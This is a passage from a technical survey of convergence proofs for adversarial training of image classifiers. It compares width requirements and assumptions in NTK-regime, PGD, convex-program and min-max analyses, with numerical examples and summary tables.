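With hidden layers, the worst perturbation no longer has a formula and the robust loss is no longer convex in the weights, so a convergence proof has to work without either. The earliest proofs rely on width, because a very wide network can fit its training data while its weights stay close to their random starting values, where the loss is almost convex. Others assume that a linear classifier could separate the data, or that no ReLU unit switches on or off under attack. Nearly all of these proofs concern networks with a single hidden layer.

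### Wide networks near their starting weights

Take a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x),

where x has length 1, each aᵣ stays at 1 or −1, and training changes only the vectors wᵣ. Their entries start as independent standard Gaussian numbers.

Suppose training moves every wᵣ by at most 10/√m. The output can then change by up to 10 at any width, because the small changes add up across units. But a unit can switch on or off only if wᵣ·x started within 10/√m of zero, which is true of about 8% of units for m = 10,000 and 0.8% for m = 1,000,000. If no unit switched, f would be exactly linear in the weights. Treating it as linear therefore causes an error of at most about 0.8 at the smaller width and 0.08 at the larger.

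The usual losses are convex in the output, so for any fixed perturbation they are almost convex in the weights of such a network. Researchers call this the *lazy regime* or the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) regime.

### The attacker as a source of new losses

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses near-convexity to analyse adversarial training. The usual NTK proofs do not carry over directly, because an attack may jump from one perturbation to another as the weights change, making the loss at the attacked inputs discontinuous. Gao and colleagues borrowed an argument from online learning, where an opponent may supply a new loss function in every round.

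In round t, the attacker looks at the weights θₜ and picks a perturbation for each picture. Let gₜ(θ) be the average loss on those perturbed pictures as a function of the weights, with the perturbations held fixed. If gₜ is convex, then for any comparison weights θ*,

gₜ(θₜ) − gₜ(θ*) ≤ ∇gₜ(θₜ)·(θₜ − θ*).

A gradient step changes the squared distance to θ* by

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² − ‖θₜ − θ*‖² = −2η∇gₜ(θₜ)·(θₜ − θ*) + η²‖∇gₜ(θₜ)‖².

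So whenever the current weights do worse than θ* on the current loss, the step moves them towards θ*, apart from the last term. Let D be the initial distance to θ* and G the greatest length of a gradient. Adding up T rounds gives

average over t of gₜ(θₜ) ≤ φ(θ*) + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

because gₜ(θ*) can never exceed the worst case φ(θ*). For a real network, the departure from linearity adds a small error.

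The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker chooses, so it still holds when there are ties or the choice jumps. However, the theorem bounds the loss against the attack used in training. It also covers an attack that leaves every picture unchanged, in which case it shows only that the ordinary training loss is small. A bound on φ itself must also include the attack's average shortfall τ, which is zero for an exact attack.

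For a ReLU network with H hidden layers, Gao and colleagues prove that at least one training step has an attacked loss within ν of the lowest φ near the starting weights. "Near" means that each layer's weight matrix lies within R/√m of its initial value, and the algorithm projects the weights back into this region after every step. The width m must be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ν⁷, and also at least of order d² for d inputs. With R = 1, ten hidden layers and ν = 0.1, the first bound is 10²³, ignoring constants. For a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, their result requires no projection and a width of order R⁴/ν².

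### Does the region contain a robust network?

These theorems compare the result of training with the best weights in the region, and even those weights may be poor. The robust loss can be small only if the region contains a network that fits every training picture under every allowed perturbation.

Gao and colleagues prove that a robust network with one hidden layer exists, assuming that an infinitely wide network in the NTK regime can fit the data robustly. They construct the finite network by randomly sampling units from the infinite one. The assumption is plausible because, for many activations, such infinite networks can approximate any continuous function. But doing so may require the weights to move a distance R that grows exponentially with the input dimension d. For the activation ReLU(z)², the case they worked out, the required width is 1/ν raised to a power proportional to d. This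 exponential width comes from proving that a robust network exists, while the optimisation itself needs only a width polynomial in R and 1/ν.

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) avoids the exponential dependence on d by constructing a robust network explicitly. The paper uses ordinary ReLU units, one hidden layer and no projection. It assumes that all inputs, attacked or not, have length 1, that any two training examples are at least s apart, and that the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε.

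Two vectors of length 1 at distance r have inner product 1 − r²/2. An attacked copy of example xᵢ therefore has inner product at least 1 − ε²/2 with xᵢ, and at most 1 − (s − ε)²/2 with any other example. The gap between these two numbers is q/2, where q = s(s − 2ε). A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 inside the gap can thus identify which example the attacked input came from. With a polynomial p in place of the step function, the classifier

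F(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ p(xᵢ·x)

returns nearly the right label yᵢ throughout each perturbation set. A polynomial of degree (24/q)·ln(48n/ν) is accurate enough for n examples, and a wide ReLU network near its starting weights can imitate it.

The network must behave like its linear approximation at all inputs at once, because the attacker may choose any of them. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a fixed input, this fails with probability only about exp(−m^(1/3)). A fine grid of inputs has about exp(d log m) points, so a width polynomial in d makes a failure anywhere on the grid unlikely. Earlier bounds on this probability would have required exponential width at this step.

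The final width is polynomial in d and in (n/ν)^(1/q). For random points, s is about 1.22, so q ≈ 1.38 when ε = 0.05. But if two examples are only 0.2 apart, q is 0.02 and the exponent 1/q is 50. Zhang and colleagues found that very close pairs were rare in a sample of 500 CIFAR10 pictures, and they suggest leaving such pairs out.

The polynomial bound can also be enormous. The proof allows the coefficients of p to be as large as about (48n/ν)^(100/q), and the required width grows with them. For 1,000 examples, ν = 0.1 and q = 1.38, this limit on the coefficients exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰. A sharper proof might need far less width, but this one does not explain why networks of ordinary size can fit attacked pictures.

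### Can weights near their starting values be robust?

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that one version of the lazy regime contains no robust networks. In the network f above, they allow each unit's weights to move by at most C/√m from their starting values, for a constant C. With high probability over the starting weights, one gradient step of length about 1/√d on a given input then changes the network's answer, for all weights in this region simultaneously. If adversarial training stays in the region, the test error under attack is therefore at least 90% for any data distribution on the unit sphere.

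The argument extends the one by Bubeck and colleagues for random networks. In the scaling used here, the initial gradient with respect to the input has length about √(d/2). Moving every unit by C/√m changes the output by at most C and the gradient by at most C plus a small contribution from units that switch on or off. In high dimensions, a short step is therefore still enough to change the output's sign.

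The theorem requires a network width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24), where d is the number of input entries. If that constant is 1, both conditions can hold only when d is about three million or more, so the theorem does not apply directly to MNIST.

Experiments on the digits 0 and 1 nevertheless showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained networks with PGD and projected the weights back into the region after each step. With 784 pixels, a width of 1,000 and C = 10, accuracy under attack collapsed once perturbations exceeded about 5/√d, or 0.18 for pictures of length 1. They then fixed the perturbation length at 0.2 and varied the region's radius. Networks became completely robust to PGD when the radius was just above 25/√m, but accuracy under attack quickly fell to zero at smaller radii.

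A rough calculation fits this. The initial slope is about 20 for 784 pixels, so an attack of length 0.2 can lower the output by about 4. The weights must therefore move far enough to raise the output above 4 or to flatten the slope. For a fixed perturbation length, this means the required C grows like √d.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues' assumption may be false, but the theorems need not conflict. Gao and colleagues allow R to grow with d, and the exponential width in the case they work out is above the upper limit of exp(d^0.24). They also pair each unit with a copy whose output has the opposite sign, so the network's output starts at exactly zero everywhere, with no slope to overcome.

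Zhang and colleagues start from a smaller output and let the weights move further. In the scaling used for f, each unit may move by R/m^(1/6) instead of C/√m, which for a million units is R/10 instead of C/1,000. If m is large enough compared with R, few units switch even over the longer distance, so the network remains almost linear in its weights. A network can therefore be almost linear in its weights and robust on the training set, but the narrower region that many NTK proofs use is too small for this.

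### Analysing PGD itself

The theorems above apply to any attack, whether or not it finds damaging perturbations. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), Mianjy and Arora analyse PGD as well as the weight updates. They study two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer of any width. The units are *leaky* ReLUs, which output max(αz, z) with α between 0 and 1, so their slope is never zero. The data must be linearly separable with a margin γ larger than the attacker's Euclidean radius ε.

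Let z = y f(x + δ), which is positive when the answer is correct. The weight update lowers the usual loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), but the attacker maximises its reflection about the origin, −log(1 + exp(z)). Both fall as z rises, so an attacker that solved the maximisation exactly would choose the same perturbation for either. The choice does affect a gradient method, because the slopes differ. At z = 10, where the network is confidently right, the slope in z has magnitude about 0.00005 for the usual loss and almost 1 for the reflected loss. The reflected loss is also concave in z, so if f were linear in δ, the inner problem would be concave and gradient ascent would solve it.

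A leaky ReLU network is not linear in δ, so the theorem covers only attacks strong enough to outweigh the nonlinearity. It assumes that, with the output weights scaled to ±1/√m and the hidden weights scaled to total length 1, some allowed perturbation pushes z down to −β or lower, where β is at least 2ε(1 − α). The harm of a perturbation is defined as 1/(1 + exp(z)), with z computed from the unscaled hidden weights, so it is close to 0 for a confident correct answer and close to 1 for a confident wrong one. After K steps of size η, PGD finds a perturbation at least half as harmful as the one assumed to exist, up to an error of 2ε²/(ηK). The perturbation PGD finds might still leave the answer correct, since half of a harm of 0.5 is 0.25, which corresponds to z ≈ 1.1.

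The analysis of the weight updates follows the classical perceptron proof. No attack can reduce the margin below γ − ε, so every update moves the weights in a fixed good direction by an amount proportional to the harm. Each update also increases the squared length of the weights by at most a constant multiple of the step size. If the harm stayed large, the weights' component in the good direction would eventually exceed their length, which is impossible.

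Training needs at most on the order of 1/((γ − ε)²α²ν²) updates to reach an error of 2ν on new data, where the error counts only inputs for which an attack can reach −β. For inputs of length at most 1, with γ = 0.3, ε = 0.1, α = 0.75 and ν = 0.05, the bound is about 1.4 million updates. Because PGD needs shorter steps as the weights grow, the bound on attack steps over the whole run is about four trillion.

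A more serious limitation is that the theorem is informative about robustness only when α is at least ½, whereas practitioners typically use values such as 0.01. The scaled network's output changes by at most ε over a distance of ε, so if an attack can lower z to −2ε(1 − α), then z was at most ε(2α − 1) before the attack. For α below ½ this is negative, so the network was already wrong on the unaltered input. Shrinking the output weights does not help, because it permits a smaller β but shrinks all the outputs in proportion. For α = 1 the network is linear and the guarantee covers every attack.

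Reflection does matter for evaluation. Mianjy and Arora trained networks with 100 ReLU units to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, and measured test errors under attack:

| Training | FGSM | PGD, ℓ2 | Reflected PGD, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.6% | 0.3% | 25.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Reflected PGD, ℓ2 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Plain ℓ2 PGD barely revealed the ordinary network's weakness, apparently because the gradient of the usual loss was almost zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so reflecting the loss made no difference to it. On CIFAR10, with ε = 8/255 and 16 attack steps, a residual network reached 48.9% accuracy under attack with the usual loss and 48.8% with the reflected one.

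With ten classes, the attacker also has to choose which wrong class to target. Mianjy and Arora chose the most likely one, but they give a linear example in which this fails even though targeting another wrong class would succeed.

### A convex program

*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) replaces gradient descent with a solver that finds a global minimum. It builds on Pilanci and Ergen's result for ordinary training of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a single output and a penalty on large weights.

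A hidden unit is on for some training examples and off for the others. Once this pattern is fixed, the unit's output on the training set is linear in its weights. The convex program has two weight vectors for every possible pattern, one for units that raise the output and one for units that lower it. Linear constraints ensure that each vector produces its pattern. The program has the same minimum as the original problem if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 units always suffice for n examples.

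The adversarial version requires each pattern to hold throughout the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ attacker, every weight vector v must satisfy

|x·v| ≥ ε‖v‖₁ for every training input x.

No unit can then switch on or off under attack, so the output is linear in each perturbation. The attacker's gain is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the combined weights, as with a linear classifier. Bai and colleagues obtain exact convex programs of this kind for the squared loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)).

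The constraint excludes every network with a unit that switches near any training picture, even networks that might be more robust. The program's minimum is therefore an upper bound on the lowest robust loss, where both include the weight penalty.

The size of the full program is also a problem. For data of rank r, ordinary training has up to 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r patterns, and training with perturbations has up to 2ⁿ. Even for ordinary training, the bound on the number of operations for the full CIFAR10 training set exceeds 10^11,000. Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random. They prove that if ordinary training uses (n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 sampled patterns, then with probability at least 1 − ξ, one more random pattern would have at most a ψ chance of improving the solution. For 600 pictures and ψ = ξ = 0.1, this requires about 60,000 patterns. The result does not bound how far the solution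 is from the full program's minimum.

Their CIFAR10 experiment used 600 small pictures from two classes and only 36 patterns, too few for the theorem to apply. The network trained with the convex program still kept 66.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.4% for the network from PGD training. The convex program reached an objective of 0.65, while PGD training ended at 0.82. Since the convex objective is an upper bound, gradient training had apparently stopped far from the best network. On a smaller medical dataset, the convex program had the higher objective, 0.97 against 0.70 for PGD training. Its accuracy under PGD was still slightly higher, at 75.7% against 74.0%.

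### Games between two networks

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proved convergence to a saddle point when each player trains a network with one hidden layer and the players take gradient steps in turn. The loss must be strongly convex in the outputs of the minimiser's network and strongly concave in those of the maximiser's, although it has neither property as a function of the weights. The activations must be smooth, which excludes ReLU.

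The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap to the best value. A player with zero gradient has therefore found a best response, even in a non-convex problem. The condition holds for each player as long as small changes in the weights can move the network's outputs in every direction. Wide networks with random initial weights have this property at the start of training. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the weights travel too short a distance during training for the networks to lose it.

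The required width is of order n³/d, which does not grow exponentially with any quantity. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10, it is about 40 billion units per network, ignoring other factors.

The theorem does not cover ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker chooses a separate δ for each picture. This δ passes through the trainer's own network, so the loss is not concave in δ. A second theorem lets the players choose inputs instead of weights, but both networks stay fixed at random values, so there is no classifier to train. An attacker that trained its own network to generate perturbations would match the first theorem more closely, but the perturbations would still pass through the classifier.

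### Networks that learn features

Some proofs track how the hidden units change during training, but they require strong assumptions about the data. Under such assumptions, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Feature Purification* that ordinary training produces a ReLU network that small perturbations can fool. They also prove that training against a simple gradient attack gives robustness to every perturbation of the same size, which is a stronger conclusion than the NTK theorems provide. In their account, ordinary training leaves small mixtures of many features in each hidden unit's weights, and adversarial training removes them.

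*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* reaches a related result for a convolutional network with one hidden layer and the smoothed ReLU described earlier. Its artificial data contain robust features, which appear in few places but are hard to perturb, and non-robust features, which appear in many places but are easy to perturb. Ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

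Even without an attacker, convergence to a robust solution can be very slow in a tiny non-linear network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network of two ReLU units trained on two points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. From almost every starting point with loss below ½, ordinary gradient descent moves the decision boundary towards 0, the most robust position. However, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. The rate is this slow because the boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant while its denominator, the difference between the two weights, grows like ln t. The proof does not cover adversarial training, which might move the boundary faster.

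### The distance from practice

The table compares the main convergence theorems. Here ν is the target accuracy, and width is the number of hidden units per layer.

| Theorem | Network | Width | Data | Attacker | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep | ReLU, H hidden layers | R⁹H¹⁶/ν⁷ | Inputs of length 1 | Any | Attacked loss within ν of the best φ nearby |
| Gao and colleagues, shallow | Smooth, one hidden layer | R⁴/ν², with R possibly exponential in d | A robust fit exists in the NTK regime | Any | Small attacked training loss |
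| Zhang and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | Polynomial in d and (n/ν)^(1/q) | Examples more than 2ε apart | Any | Small attacked training loss |
| Mianjy and Arora | Leaky ReLU, one hidden layer | Any | Linearly separable, margin above ε | PGD on the reflected loss | Few test errors under strong attacks |
| Bai and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | Up to two units per pattern | Any | Exact formula | Global minimum of an upper bound |
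| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Smooth, one hidden layer per player | n³/d | Well-spread inputs, n ≥ d | A second network | Saddle point |

None of these theorems covers max-pooling or batch normalisation. Max-pooling may be the smaller obstacle in the NTK regime, since a pooling unit, like a ReLU, should rarely switch when the weights hardly move. With batch normalisation, the output is no longer linear in the weights even when no unit switches. Batch normalisation also makes the output for each picture depend on the rest of the batch. The online argument could allow for this dependence, because the attacker may supply any loss, but the loss must still be nearly convex in the weights.

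The theory matches practice more closely in the attack than in the architecture. The theorems of Gao and Zhang apply to unmodified multi-step PGD, and in practice the recorded loss falls close to zero in large networks. However, the theorems do not bound the shortfall τ, so they do not bound the robust loss either.

Robust networks also seem to end up far from their starting weights. Almost all the first-layer weights in the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues were zero, unlike a slightly altered set of random weights. Explaining such a network would require a theorem that covers large changes in the weights, and researchers do not yet have a general result of that kind even for ordinary training. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves convergence for ReLU networks with one hidden layer outside the usual NTK and infinite-width settings, but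 it requires the input dimension to exceed the square of the number of training examples. For 784-pixel digits, that allows at most 27 training images, ignoring constants.
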